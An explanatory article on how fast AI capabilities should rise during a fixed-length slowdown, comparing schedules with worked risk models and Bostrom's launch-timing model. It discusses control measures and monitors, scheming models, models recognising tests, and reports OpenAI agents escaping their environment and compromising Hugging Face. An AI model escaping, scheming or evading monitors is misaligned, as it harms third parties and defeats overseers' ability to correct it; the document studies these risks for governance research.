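# How fast AI capabilities should rise during a slowdown of fixed length

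## The scheduling problem and its three basic answers

An AI slowdown is a period in which governments or companies deliberately slow the rise in capabilities of the most advanced AI systems. A pause is a slowdown in which capabilities do not rise at all. People who propose slowdowns mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the chance that it takes control of the world away from people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the usual reason for delay in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026): society gets more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

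Most debate about slowdowns is about whether to have one and how long it should last. Suppose the length is already fixed at six years, and at the end humans must let advanced AI systems run further AI development. The remaining question is how capabilities should rise in between. Let *c*(*t*) be the capability of the best model at time *t*, with the slowdown running from 0 to *T*. The starting level *c*(0) is whatever exists when the slowdown begins, and the final level *c*(*T*) must be high enough for AI systems to take over AI development. The curve also cannot rise faster than it would under unrestrained development. Within those limits, the people in charge can choose any curve.

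How fast capabilities rise during a slowdown could matter more than how many years it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends one detailed slowdown proposal and was written by a member of the team behind it. It argues that a five-year slowdown might reduce the risk of AI takeover far more than a ten-year slowdown that stops at a low level of capability, if developers in the shorter one scale up quickly but safely at the start and then get good safety research out of their models.

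### Why there may be a deadline

The deadline is the latest time at which AI systems can take over the management of AI development. A rival can set this deadline, since a company that is a year ahead of its competitors has only that year to spend on safety. One commenter on Katja Grace's *AI pause*, a short post in favour of pausing as soon as possible, observes that talk of being able to pause for "a few months" usually refers to this kind of lead. The company cannot use the whole lead itself, because the AI systems that take over will also need some of that time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* tentatively estimates that if the systems start out in good shape, perhaps one month of lead would give them a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. On that guess, a company twelve months ahead has about eleven months to schedule.

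An agreement between countries removes the rival for a while but creates a new deadline. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, though estimates of how long such deals last vary a good deal. Cheating comes next. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing AI chips, and a secret project running on those chips could reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous system, inspecting large data centres no longer offers protection. A six-year legal cap on AI development also creates a deadline, because the legislature may not renew it when it expires.

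Without a deadline, the scheduling problem mostly disappears. A year spent at a low level of capability would not reduce the time available at a higher one, so developers could stop at each level for as long as the evidence warranted. *We're not ready* describes something like this, with small increases in capability, each followed by a pause, possibly for decades, until it is clear how to make the next one at negligible risk of catastrophe. Redwood Research also regards ample time at every stage as the ideal but doubts that anyone will get it. Delay would still carry risks even without a deadline. Astral Codex Ten points to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent, and expects these to be reasons to limit the delay to decades rather than centuries.

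### Handoff and the two capability thresholds

Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development, including the safety work and the strategic decisions. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that might be untrustworthy, calls this "deferring to AIs". In a full handoff, humans trust the systems with everything and have no fallback. If the systems turned out to seek power for themselves, nobody could stop them. Handoff can also be partial, as when a company leaves research to AI but keeps strategy for its human staff. Handoff leaves open who governs the world. Redwood wants the systems to stay open to correction by some human institution, and wants humans to keep the long-run decisions about values.

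Redwood's reason for deliberately delegating to AI systems is that, past some level of capability, human precautions stop working anyway, and developers who refuse to delegate fall behind those who do. AI systems no smarter than top human experts might still work more than thirty times faster. Alternatives include computer emulations of human minds or a pause of several decades while human researchers work on the problem, but Redwood thinks these are probably harder to achieve.

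Until handoff, safety can rest on controllability, meaning that people can use a model without catastrophe even if its goals are not what its developers intended. This differs from alignment, which is about the goals themselves. Astral Codex Ten describes what control might involve. The AI would run in a guarded data centre with an outside connection so slow that copying the model out would take decades. Guards would search people for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the model does and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

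The maximum controllable level, or Max-C, is the highest capability level at which such precautions still work without being too burdensome. A model can exceed Max-C because it is able to defeat the precautions, or because precautions strong enough to control it would impose a greater burden than its work is worth.

The minimum handoff level, or Min-H, is the lowest general capability level at which handoff could work if the AI were also trustworthy. Min-H depends only on capability, so a model can reach it while scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while working against them. After building a model at this level, developers still have the harder part of the job, making that model (or another like it) trustworthy.

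If the minimum capability level for handoff is below the maximum level that developers can contain, some models will be capable enough to take over the work and still weak enough to contain. Developers can keep such a model contained while they test it, try to correct it, and use it for the research that would justify trusting it. Redwood recommends handing off near the bottom of this range, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and because the first systems in charge can decide whether to pass the job to smarter ones. It allows that the best level for supervised research *before* handoff could be substantially higher.

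If the maximum controllable level is the lower one, the range is empty, and nobody can contain a model able to take over. Developers would have to do their safety research on weaker models before moving to ones able to take over, hoping that what they learned still holds. Otherwise they would need one of the exits that avoid handoff.

Nobody knows which threshold comes first. Redwood Research describes a bad case in which handoff might require AI that learns from scarce information as efficiently as the best human experts. Given far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, such a system could quickly become superhuman at most things, and by then the precautions might have failed. Redwood tentatively thinks handoff does not require this ability. The thresholds can also move. Better precautions raise the maximum controllable level. Training AI in the skills that safety work needs and AI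 companies may neglect, such as conceptual research and strategic judgement, lowers the general capability that handoff requires.

### Three timetables

An example with invented units makes the schedules easy to compare, although real capabilities do not come in even steps. The slowdown lasts six years, and twelve equal steps separate the best model at its start from the model that will receive the handoff. The minimum handoff level is step 11 and the maximum controllable level is step 13, so there is a usable range between them.

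| | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of year 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| End of year 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| End of year 3 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| End of year 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| End of year 5 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| End of year 6 (handoff) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Under a front-loaded schedule, developers raise capabilities early and then hold them near the highest level they judge controllable until handoff. Here the climb takes two years and the hold lasts four. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, follows roughly this pattern.

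Under an even schedule, capabilities rise at a steady, reduced rate throughout the slowdown, in this example by two steps a year. Small increases with pauses between them, as in *We're not ready*, can give the same average rate, provided that someone sets the date of the last increase.

Under a back-loaded schedule, developers hold capabilities low for most of the slowdown and raise them quickly just before handoff. For the first four years, researchers have only the models that existed at the start to study, and governments build up their inspectorates. The entire increase in capabilities happens in years five and six.

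All three schedules begin and end at the same level, but they differ in how long people live with strong AI before handing over to it. Models above step 6 exist for five years on the front-loaded schedule, three on the even one and one on the back-loaded one. Both uneven schedules include a climb of six steps a year, which comes at the start of the period on the front-loaded schedule and at the end on the back-loaded one.

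### What "pause later" means

People who want to "pause late" want to keep going now and stop once models are powerful, which is the front-loaded schedule. "Late" refers to the level of capability, so the phrase can be mistaken for a wish to put off strong AI. In the table, the front-loaded hold begins after two years, with four still to run, while the back-loaded hold begins on the first day.

According to Grace, people who want to wait reason that pausing at the last possible moment gives researchers the most advanced AI possible to help them during the pause. Grace adds that they assume, without saying so, that there is a limited stock of "pausing credit" which an early pause would use up.

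The opposite demand, to pause now, is harder to translate into a schedule. If the deadline is fixed and handoff must happen at the end, pausing now means capabilities must rise quickly later, which is a back-loaded schedule. But many people who want a pause now do not accept the fixed deadline. Grace thinks that pausing once would make it much more likely that the world pauses again, in which case an early pause would add to the total slowdown time instead of using it up. This is a disagreement about *T*, which the table does not cover.

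There are also intermediate positions. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends moving slowly through "critical windows", the ranges of capability in which work on reducing risk has the most effect. Developers following that advice might advance quickly at first and then slowly, without ever pausing.

### Overhang and safety tax

The means to raise AI capabilities can keep accumulating even while capabilities are held down. Overhang, sometimes called dry tinder, is the stock of unused computing power and methods that would allow a sudden rise in capabilities if restraint ended. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how extra computing power would affect an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes the process about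 five times faster. At that rate, a hundred times as much would make it about twenty-five times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. Banned software techniques add to the overhang because a country or company that breaks the agreement can start using them all at once.

Overhang can build up under any of the schedules. It builds up during the long hold near the top on the front-loaded schedule, and while capabilities are low on the back-loaded one, where it is then used deliberately for the final climb.

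One reason to keep building computers anyway is the safety tax, which is the extra resources, usually computing power, needed to reach a given capability by a safer method. In the standard example, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which monitors can read. A model that reasons in internal numerical states, sometimes called neuralese, might get the same results with less computing power but would be much harder to monitor. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that countries in a verified slowdown could agree to ban neuralese and make up the lost performance with more computing power. However, the same data centres become overhang if the agreement fails. Forethought leans towards starting with a freeze on hardware and letting software improve slowly, but grants that raising capabilities through hardware growth is probably safer as long as the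 agreement holds.

### Four considerations

Four considerations recur in arguments about which schedule to choose. Stronger models may multiply the rate of useful safety research by a factor known as research uplift. Developers may misjudge which models they can control, and so stop at a capability level that is too high or too low. Inspectors must be able to enforce whatever limit applies, which may get easier or harder as AI improves and spreads. Political will to keep capabilities down may grow or fade during the slowdown.

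## Arguments about when a year of slowdown is worth most

When the length of a slowdown is fixed, the more time developers spend with weak models, the less they have with strong ones. Choosing a schedule means deciding at which level of capability a year does the most good, and weighing that benefit against the danger of having models that capable.

### Crunch time and the surgical pause

The case for front-loading took shape in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. In that debate, "crunch time" meant the period just before anyone deploys a system able to cause an existential catastrophe. On this view, extra time before such a system arrives is good, and extra time during crunch time is especially good because researchers can then experiment on models much like the dangerous one. It also gives the company building the dangerous system longer to do the extra work needed to make it safe. Showing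 governments what powerful AI can do may also be easier during this period.

Some slowdowns therefore do harm. If the leading companies all slow down while danger is still far off, they delay it a little but use up some of the lead they will want later. If they slow down together during crunch time, the delay comes when it is worth most.

Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate that year drew partly on points made by one participant, Zach Stein-Perlman, and called this strategy the "surgical pause". The argument is that alignment research goes better with more advanced AI to experiment on, so the pause should come right before dangerous AI and last almost as long as the lead over the nearest rival. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for 1.9999 years. That figure is tongue-in-cheek, and it leaves no time for the AI systems that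 take over, which Redwood Research guesses might need about a month. In theory, a single leading company could carry out a surgical pause without anyone else's agreement.

The problem is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. Supporters suggest using very conservative estimates of both, but a company that stops early does its research with weaker models, and one that assumes a short lead gives itself less time.

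Michael Dickens, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), doubts that companies could decide sensibly whether to pause at the last moment. Pausing would certainly wreck a company's profits and may let a rival build the dangerous system anyway, while continuing might kill everyone. Dickens expects this pressure to distort what the company believes about the risk. His objection applies most strongly to a company acting alone. Under a fixed-term agreement, governments have already decided to hold capabilities down, though somebody still has to decide which model is the last one before the hold.

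People also disagree about whether crunch time has already begun. The original 2023 account put it in the future and predicted that models with nearly dangerous capabilities would provide about a year's warning. One commenter replied that it was already under way, especially since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Newer evidence comes from Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

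An escape of that kind looks like the warning the 2023 account predicted. It is weaker evidence for the other half of the idea, that safety research has become much more productive. If both halves are now true, people who want to pause late should agree with those who want to pause now.

### How much more a late year might be worth

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, tentatively suggests that for problems AI could help solve, a pause might plausibly be ten times as useful if it starts once AI can help significantly. He would rather have an international pause in two years than one today, and he thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. Others in the field have guessed a similar ratio for safety research. These are intuitions, and experiments on how much AI helps research can test only part of them.

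*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a plan for a company with a short lead, argues that the later the company slows down, the more AI speeds up its safety work. The summary adds that, given the expected precautions, the risk of reaching the point where the company slows down has to be fairly low compared with the risk of going further, a premise the plan leaves unstated.

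The same plan gives a reason to expect the multiplier to level off. As long as people can't trust the AI, they have to understand its research well enough to check it. Past some point, a smarter model would produce work faster than its overseers could follow, and they would have to hold it back. The plan predicts that this limit will apply at roughly the minimum handoff level, and that raising capabilities above that level before handoff would therefore bring little gain.

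The multiplier may also vary a lot between kinds of research. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that AI can most safely take over research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Developers could then use a great deal of that research to help automate the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual alignment research. Conceptual research may take longer to automate. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, even though the team behind it spent much of 2025 on them.

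Davidson is more hopeful about such work. He points out that experiments slow down science and technology, whereas philosophy needs only thinking, and AI systems have been fairly good at it so far. His debate opponent disagreed, arguing that philosophy and long-range strategy lack the plentiful data and quick feedback that AI training depends on. Models might even slow these fields down by persuading people of bad ideas faster than they produce good ones. On this view, it would be better to pause now and make AI good at philosophy and strategy first. This argument for an early pause accepts the main premise of front-loading, because the early years would be used to make the later ones more productive.

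How much time an early pause takes away later depends on how fast AI progresses once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. In the other, developers catch up to an underlying curve as soon as they are free to, so the pause shortens the period that follows. AI Impacts thinks reality is somewhere between the two models but does not know where. Suppose a one-year pause today would shorten crunch time by six months. The pause is then worthwhile only if a year of crunch time is worth less than two ordinary years. If it is worth ten, the pause gains the value of one ordinary year and loses the value of five.

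A fixed deadline makes the trade-off harsher, because each year spent at a low capability level leaves one less year at a high level. If danger played no part in the choice, developers should raise capabilities early whenever a year at a high level is worth even slightly more than a year at a low one.

### Whether findings carry over from weak models to strong ones

Research on weak models helps at handoff only if the results still apply to the model that takes over. Much of today's alignment work depends on people understanding what models produce. As *Alignment is not solved* points out, developers rely on this when they create training data, read transcripts and judge whether a change has helped. Once people can no longer follow what models are doing on many tasks, many current methods will no longer work as they do now. Developers would be raising the score on a test they could neither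 inspect nor fully trust.

Some work should carry over better. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* considers a harder version of the question, which is whether findings on large language models would still apply to another kind of AI. It lists black-box evaluations, which study a system only through its inputs and outputs, and the software for running them among the things that would transfer directly. But an old test is easier to run on a new model than to interpret, because a stronger model may be better at recognising that it is being tested, and a good score then means less.

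In the working notes *Slow down AI*, Matuschak thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, probably needed stronger models. But much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, came from very small systems. So a long period with weak models would probably help some research programmes and hold back others.

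There is a little statistical evidence on whether patterns found in one set of models hold in the next. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared the capability scores of 21 models with their results on tests of misalignment and found a moderate correlation of −0.45. The correlation was +0.07 across 19 models added later, so the pattern had nearly disappeared. The samples are small, and the correlation varied even among the new models, from +0.54 for six of them to +0.01 for the other thirteen.

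The same study found that models with similar capability scores could differ a lot in safety depending on which organisation made them. After adjustment for capability, the maker accounted for about a third of the variation on one safety measure and more than half on another. The study compared different companies' models and did not test whether a particular method keeps working as one company's models improve. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict safety at the next capability level by extrapolating from the last one.

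If findings carry over badly from weaker models to stronger ones, the back-loaded schedule is affected most, because its researchers spend four of the six years on models quite unlike the one that takes over. Front-loading reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the AI systems that take over will build smarter successors, and nobody will have tested the findings on those.

### Work that does not need stronger models

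Supporters of an early pause answer that very little effort has gone into the theory of alignment compared with building AI, and that some of this work might make substantial progress without any new models. If it stalls, governments can still lift the pause and let capabilities rise slowly, whereas a strong model is hard to withdraw once it is in use.

The 2023 debate included a dispute about how useful theory had been so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose thought that armchair research from before there were interesting AI systems, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had been worse than useless because it sent people down dead ends and caused lasting confusion. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had made some correct points and had roughly anticipated where alignment research later went. Astral Codex Ten found the theoretical points useful but thought most of the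 guesses about practical direction now look out of date. That record is modest, but the field that produced it was small and poorly funded.

The argument based on keeping options open is strong when the slowdown has no set end date. It is weaker under a deadline, because time spent finding out that theory needs stronger models cannot be recovered.

Some people would raise capabilities in steps with stops between them, much as *We're not ready* does, and end each stop only when there is broad agreement that scientists understand the strongest current models. They think things will go badly if people never understand the most complex AI systems of the time. This approach can defeat its own purpose if the slowdown lasts six years and must finish at a required capability level. If the first stop takes four years, developers must fit all the remaining steps into the last two, so capabilities rise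 steeply at the end, as in the back-loaded schedule.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), proposes a more flexible version, in which restraint applies at every level of capability and developers must meet safety standards before moving up to the next. Carlsmith thinks it misleading to imagine one big pause in which researchers solve the problem, after which the race resumes as before. The standards could change with circumstances, and it might make sense to lower them if, for instance, projects outside the agreement were catching up.

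Carlsmith also warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before each step, because waiting has risks too. He puts an individual's yearly chance of death at roughly 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

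Carlsmith's test is for deciding whether to delay at all. Under a fixed deadline the delay is happening anyway, so another year at the current capability level is worthwhile only if it is more useful than a year at the next level up. A year at the current level could pass Carlsmith's test by a wide margin and still be less useful than that alternative.

One of Carlsmith's points favours holding capabilities low. As AI enables more people to make biological weapons, the background risk may rise, and defences may not keep pace. Someone who expects this has a reason to pause earlier, whatever happens to the pace of research.

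### Small steps

An even schedule appeals to people who doubt that anyone can choose the right time for a pause. One proposal from 2026 would slow AI so that the amount of progress made during 2025 takes five to ten years. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and continue until superintelligence, so nobody would have to decide when to begin it. Workers would have more time to retrain, and legislators would have more time to provide for people who lose their jobs.

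If the deadline is fixed, the rate must equal the distance to the handoff level divided by the time available. At the proposed rate, six years would bring as much progress as about seven to fourteen months at the 2025 pace. If the minimum handoff level is further away than that, either the rate must be higher or the schedule must end with a sprint.

Critics replied that a pause would have most of the same advantages and, being simpler, would be easier for governments to carry out and enforce. They argued that picking a rate is hard, like timing a pause, and that it would be no easier to know when scaling could safely continue than when a pause could safely end. The bluntest critics said that scaling adds no evidence beyond the fact that everyone is still alive.

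That last point goes too far. Scaling in small steps can reveal failures that are serious enough to learn from but mild enough to survive, such as the Hugging Face incident. Davidson compared a pause with a slowdown that causes the same total delay, which is the comparison that matters most for a schedule. He leaned towards the slowdown because it lets researchers work on alignment problems as they appear.

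How much the smaller steps help depends on how long it takes to test a model. In the earlier twelve-step example, capabilities rise by two steps a year on the even schedule and by six steps a year during the fast climbs on the other two schedules. If a thorough safety evaluation takes four months, then by the time the results come in, capabilities have risen by two-thirds of a step on the even schedule and by two steps during a fast climb. The front-loaded climb was meant to stop at step 12, and step 13 was the highest level that anyone could control. Developers who kept climbing while they waited for results could pass that limit before they learned where it was.

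Developers on a front-loaded schedule could avoid much of this by raising capabilities more slowly over the last few steps. They would have less time at the highest capability level but a better chance of stopping at the right level.

### Critical windows

Felipe Calero builds a theory around this kind of compromise in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026). In his theory, preparation has the most effect in a critical window before capabilities reach the fully dangerous range. For misalignment, this window is when researchers are close enough to the dangerous capability to experiment on it and to build "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault so that people can study it. Other risks have their own windows. The one for mass unemployment might open just as job losses begin, when people are most willing to vote for new protections.

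Calero objects that short, early pauses delay the critical window without lengthening it. If a six-month pause ends well before the window, capabilities reach the window six months later but pass through it at the usual speed, so researchers get no extra time there. They may even get slightly less, because the overhang from the pause makes capabilities rise faster once it ends, and this catching up may still be under way when capabilities enter the window.

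A slowdown that begins before the window and lasts until capabilities have passed through it does make them rise more slowly within it. Calero would maximise time weighted by how much good work people can do at each capability level, rather than total time near dangerous AI. More time there gives thieves more chances to steal a model and outsiders more chances to copy it, so developers who spend that time without doing useful work may leave everyone worse off.

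The capability level at which slowing down is most useful can also change. After enough time at one level, researchers will have run the obvious experiments, and each further month will teach them less. Calero would then let capabilities rise a little before slowing them again. This is a real objection to the front-loaded schedule's flat four-year hold. It suggests raising capabilities quickly to somewhere below the maximum controllable level and then slowly from there, perhaps with a full pause along the way.

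The window in which a slowdown is worth most has no clear start or end, and people may be in it without knowing. Calero therefore argues for controls that governments can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. Pausing too early would freeze capabilities at a level where safety work has little effect, and would also stop anyone from learning where the window is.

Calero still thinks a full pause could be right if harm jumps suddenly as capabilities rise, if no warning signs show where the danger begins, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop would leave enough time for it. A full pause could also be right if work done far from dangerous capabilities is nearly as useful as work done close to them, which people who put their hopes in theory believe.

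### A worked example

A small invented example combines these arguments. The slowdown lasts six years, and there are now three levels of capability. Stronger models allow more research each year but are more likely to escape control.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of safety research per year | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of losing control per year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |

The chance that handoff fails is exp(−*S*/20), where *S* is the total research done before handoff. With no research, failure is certain, and every 20 units of research divide the chance of failure by about 2.7.

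The front-loaded schedule spends one year at level 1, one at level 2 and four at level 3, so total research is 1 + 3 + (4 × 10) = 44 units. The chance of keeping control for all six years is 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.97⁴, or about 0.880. Handoff then fails with probability exp(−44/20), or about 0.111. The chance of both keeping control and handing off successfully is 0.880 × 0.889, or about 0.782, which leaves a total risk of about 22%. The rest of the table comes from the same calculation for the other schedules.

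| | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Total research, *S* | 44 | 28 | 17 |
| Chance of losing control before handoff | 12.0% | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Chance that handoff fails, if it happens | 11.1% | 24.7% | 42.7% |
| Total risk | 21.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% |

Front-loading triples the risk of losing control before handoff compared with back-loading, but its total risk is still much lower because the handoff is about a quarter as likely to fail. These numbers are made up, and the result depends on them. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the total risk.

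| Change to the example | Front-loaded | Even | Back-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| Only research done at level 3 counts | 23.9% | 41.2% | 62.2% |
| Level 3 yields 3 units a year, like level 2 | 51.5% | 53.2% | 62.2% |
| Output halves with each further year at a level | 40.2% | 39.6% | 49.6% |
| Every level yields 3 units a year | 47.8% | 44.8% | 43.0% |
| Safety is easier: handoff fails with probability exp(−*S*/5) | 12.0% | 7.4% | 7.1% |

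If findings from weaker models are useless at handoff, the back-loaded schedule becomes much worse, while the front-loaded schedule loses little because most of its research is done at the highest capability level.

The size of the research multiplier matters more. If level 3 is no more productive than level 2, perhaps because people cannot check the work any faster, front-loading is only slightly safer than the even schedule. If the level makes no difference to research, as the most optimistic supporters of theory might hope, the order reverses and back-loading is safest.

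The diminishing returns that Calero describes remove the advantage of a long hold. If output halves with each further year at the same level, the fourth year at level 3 yields 1.25 units instead of 10, and the even schedule produces slightly more in total.

The last row favours back-loading when the problem is easy because, if a few units of research are enough to make handoff safe, extra years with dangerous models mostly add risk. But the amount of research needed and the yearly chance of losing control are probably linked. If alignment is easy, models are less likely to try to escape, so the yearly chance of losing control should also be lower.

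With the original numbers, front-loading is better than the even schedule as long as the yearly risk at level 3 is below about 8%. Whether anyone could tell 3% from 8% in advance depends on how well people can measure controllability.

The example also shows the downside of trying theory first. Suppose developers stay at level 1 for two extra years, find that they need stronger models, and then spend one year at level 2 and two at level 3. Total research falls from 44 units to 26, and total risk rises from about 22% to 32%.

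Extra time at the highest capability level can eventually increase total risk, even with full output every year. If the deadline moved back so that the front-loaded schedule had a fifth year at level 3, total risk would fall from 21.8% to 20.4%. A sixth year would raise it to 20.6%, because by then the 3% chance of losing control outweighs the reduction in risk from the extra research.

Two simplifying assumptions favour the front-loaded schedule. The first is that the slowdown always lasts its full six years, which leaves out the risk that the agreement collapses after front-loading has already produced strong models. The second is that the chance of losing control depends only on the current capability level, so climbing quickly to level 3 is no more dangerous than climbing slowly. People who favour small steps would reject this second assumption. If the fast climb carried its own one-off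 chance of losing control, front-loading would do worse than the even schedule once that chance passed about 10%.

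## Mathematical models of when to pause

The invented example above compared schedules for a slowdown of fixed length. The published models instead calculate the best date to launch advanced AI.

Bostrom (2026) builds the most detailed of these models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately doesn't define precisely, if the aim is to give people now alive as many years of life as possible. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

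### The basic model

Without AGI, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so *x* would have to be below about 97%. If AGI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

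The more useful version allows waiting. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀, and safety work cuts it by a fraction *g* each year, so at time *t* it is *p*(*t*) = *p*₀ exp(−*rt*), with *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Expected years of life are then

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*(*t*)]/*m*₁

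The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this value is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of the results, with initial risk across the top.

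| Yearly cut in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in the top right cell. A reader who recoded the model and commented on the online version found that the value should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

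A long wait is justified only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

The same formula implies that the launch should happen once *p*(*t*) falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work cuts risk by 10% a year, that threshold is 18.6%. The short waits in the table therefore end when, by this measure, another year of ordinary deaths would outweigh the gain from another year of safety work, not when the launch has become safe.

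Bostrom then adds refinements, which change the best launch dates without changing the overall pattern much. With 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, for example, the best wait is 8 months before any refinements. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens it to 2.6 years, because a distant gain of centuries counts for less. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is to launch at once. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's lifespan, which Bostrom takes from studies in health economics, raises the best wait to 1.1 years.

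### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The part of Bostrom's analysis most relevant to schedules divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI exists, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before deploying it widely. Like supporters of the surgical pause, Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can test the real system and use its help, then slow as they use up the easier ideas.

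| Phase | Length | Yearly cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% |

The chance of catastrophe is now *p*₀ exp(−*R*), where *R* is the sum of each phase's rate multiplied by the time spent in it. Phases 2a and 2b together last 1.3 years and remove about 48% of the remaining risk. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

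Suppose Phase 1 takes five years and cuts risk by 5% a year. The best pause after that is about 9 months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. If developers can also shorten Phase 1, then at an initial risk of 20% or 50% they should get to AGI immediately and launch 1.3 years later, which is 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. At 80%, being able to shorten Phase 1 does not make the best launch date any earlier.

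Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The "swift" half follows from assuming that safety work goes much faster once the real system exists and that every year of delay leads to more deaths. The burst of safety progress in Phases 2a and 2b is a plausible guess, and Bostrom invented its rates rather than estimating them from data.

### Whose lives count

The model leaves out people who have not yet been born. Bostrom acknowledges this, and says in reply to critics that the model is one component of a fuller view and that he would not endorse it on its own. Several commenters thought the paper still used it to make general claims about what humanity should do. One pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality.

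The results change a lot if people care even modestly about later generations. The reader who recoded the model calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. In the case with 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the model's formula, the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%. No case in Bostrom's first timing table would then have an immediate launch, and every launch would come at least four years later than before. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years.

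For the other extreme, where only humanity's survival counts, a rough calculation replaces the yearly death rate with a yearly chance *b* that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to *b*/(*b* + *r*). Carlsmith's figure for *b* was roughly 0.1%. With that figure and 10% yearly progress, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 0.9%, and the wait from an initial risk of 20% grows from 8 months to 29 years. This assumes safety work keeps its pace for three decades, which looks optimistic given Bostrom's later phases.

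Better medicine would also lengthen the best pause for people who care only about the living. Suppose AGI already exists, the initial risk is 50% and progress in Phase 2c is 5% a year. If death rates fell to the post-AGI level during the pause, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. One commenter fairly complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could change the answer so much.

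Another worried that people who reran the calculation each year would delay the launch forever. In the basic model they would eventually launch, because the risk keeps falling while the threshold stays fixed.

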